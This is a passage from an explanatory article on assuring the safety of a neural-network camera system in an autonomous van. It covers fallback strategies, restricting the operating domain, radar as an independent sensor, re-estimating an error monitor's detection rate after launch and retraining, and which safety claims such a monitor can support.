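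A gentler fallback can keep h low. The van might slow slightly at the first alarm, take more images, and stop only if the alarm persists. But this lowers r, since some errors need hard braking at once. The right balance also depends on the road, since stopping may be reasonable in a quiet street but dangerous in a live motorway lane. Calling a remote assistant avoids sudden braking but takes time, and the assistant can be wrong.

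### Narrower conditions, simpler monitors and independent sensors

All 20 of the van's test errors involved cyclists at dusk. The 19,960 images that would remain if the company stopped operating at dusk contain no errors, which supports an error rate below 0.015%, better than the 0.04% achieved with the monitor. But the engineers chose this restriction after seeing the errors, so they would have to confirm the result on new images. The company would also lose its business at dusk, and Hodge and colleagues note that such limits prevent a system from being used in new situations.

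Enforcing the restriction takes a clock and a light sensor, which are much easier to validate than a learned monitor. Engineers can test a light threshold at every relevant brightness and explain why it works. But such a simple monitor supports a claim about the conditions and reveals little about individual outputs, as the flight-position monitor in the runway study showed.

Hodge and colleagues also describe a design in which a learned controller drives until a short-range calculation of possible future positions indicates danger, and then a separate safety controller takes over. The safety argument can rest mainly on the calculation and the safety controller, so the learned controller doesn't need to be nearly perfect. For the van, this would guard against bad steering decisions, but not against missed pedestrians if the calculation relies on detected objects.

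Radar could detect some of the objects that the camera misses. To show that radar misses fewer than 1% of those objects, engineers would need about 300 camera misses, all caught by radar. At one camera miss per 1,000 outputs, that again means 300,000 outputs, so validating an independent sensor by counting takes no less data. However, darkness doesn't affect radar, which is a physical reason to expect it to fail in different situations from the camera. That reason is also evidence, but it has limits, since a low wall might hide a child from both sensors.

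### Updating the estimate from field data

After launch, the engineers can use the fleet's new errors to update d. They have to label a random sample of the accepted outputs as well as the flagged ones, because a log of alarms contains none of the errors the monitor missed. Suppose they label 100,000 random outputs and find 100 errors, of which the monitor flagged 40. The new estimate of d is 40%, with an interval from about 30% to 50%, and the remaining error rate is 6 in 10,000 instead of 4. Pooling these errors with the original 20 would give 43%, but the field estimate alone is better if road conditions differ from those in the test.

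Retraining the network also changes d. Suppose the network makes 100 errors in 100,000 outputs and the monitor catches 60. The engineers then retrain the network and eliminate 50 errors, all of which the monitor used to catch. The monitor now catches only 10 of the remaining 50, so d has dropped from 60% to 20%. The same 40 errors still get through, so the van is no safer, apart from having fewer fallbacks. An engineer who combined the new error rate with the old d would report an undetected error rate of 2 in 10,000, when the correct figure is 4 in 10,000.

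ISO's specification for AI in road vehicles provides for periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and for validating and approving a system again after retraining. For a network with a monitor, this means testing the two together after either one changes.

### Claims that a check can support

Hodge and colleagues group detection methods by the part of the safety argument each can support, from the coverage of the training data to changes during operation. They also warn that a detector's accuracy does not measure safety. The table applies this approach to the van.

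| Claim | What a check can contribute | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test data cover the operational design domain | It finds images from trial drives that are unlike the test data | The trial drives may have missed the same conditions |
| The van is within its domain | It measures light, weather and position | The network may fail in conditions that look ordinary |
| Conditions have not changed since launch | It tracks the share of flagged images over several weeks | The share may stay the same while errors increase |
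| Few hazardous errors reach the driving software | It flags a measured share of this network's errors | New errors may be harder to detect |
| This particular output is correct | It ranks the output as more or less suspicious than others | A ranking gives no guarantee for one input |

Finding gaps in the test data is probably the safest use of the monitor, because a false alarm wastes only someone's time and a missed gap leaves the engineers no worse off, as long as they don't treat the absence of alarms as proof of coverage. Using the monitor to reduce the hazardous errors that reach the driving software requires much stronger evidence. A cautious safety case could set d to zero and meet its target without the monitor. Any error the monitor caught would then add to the safety margin, but the engineers would still have to include the harm from its false alarms.
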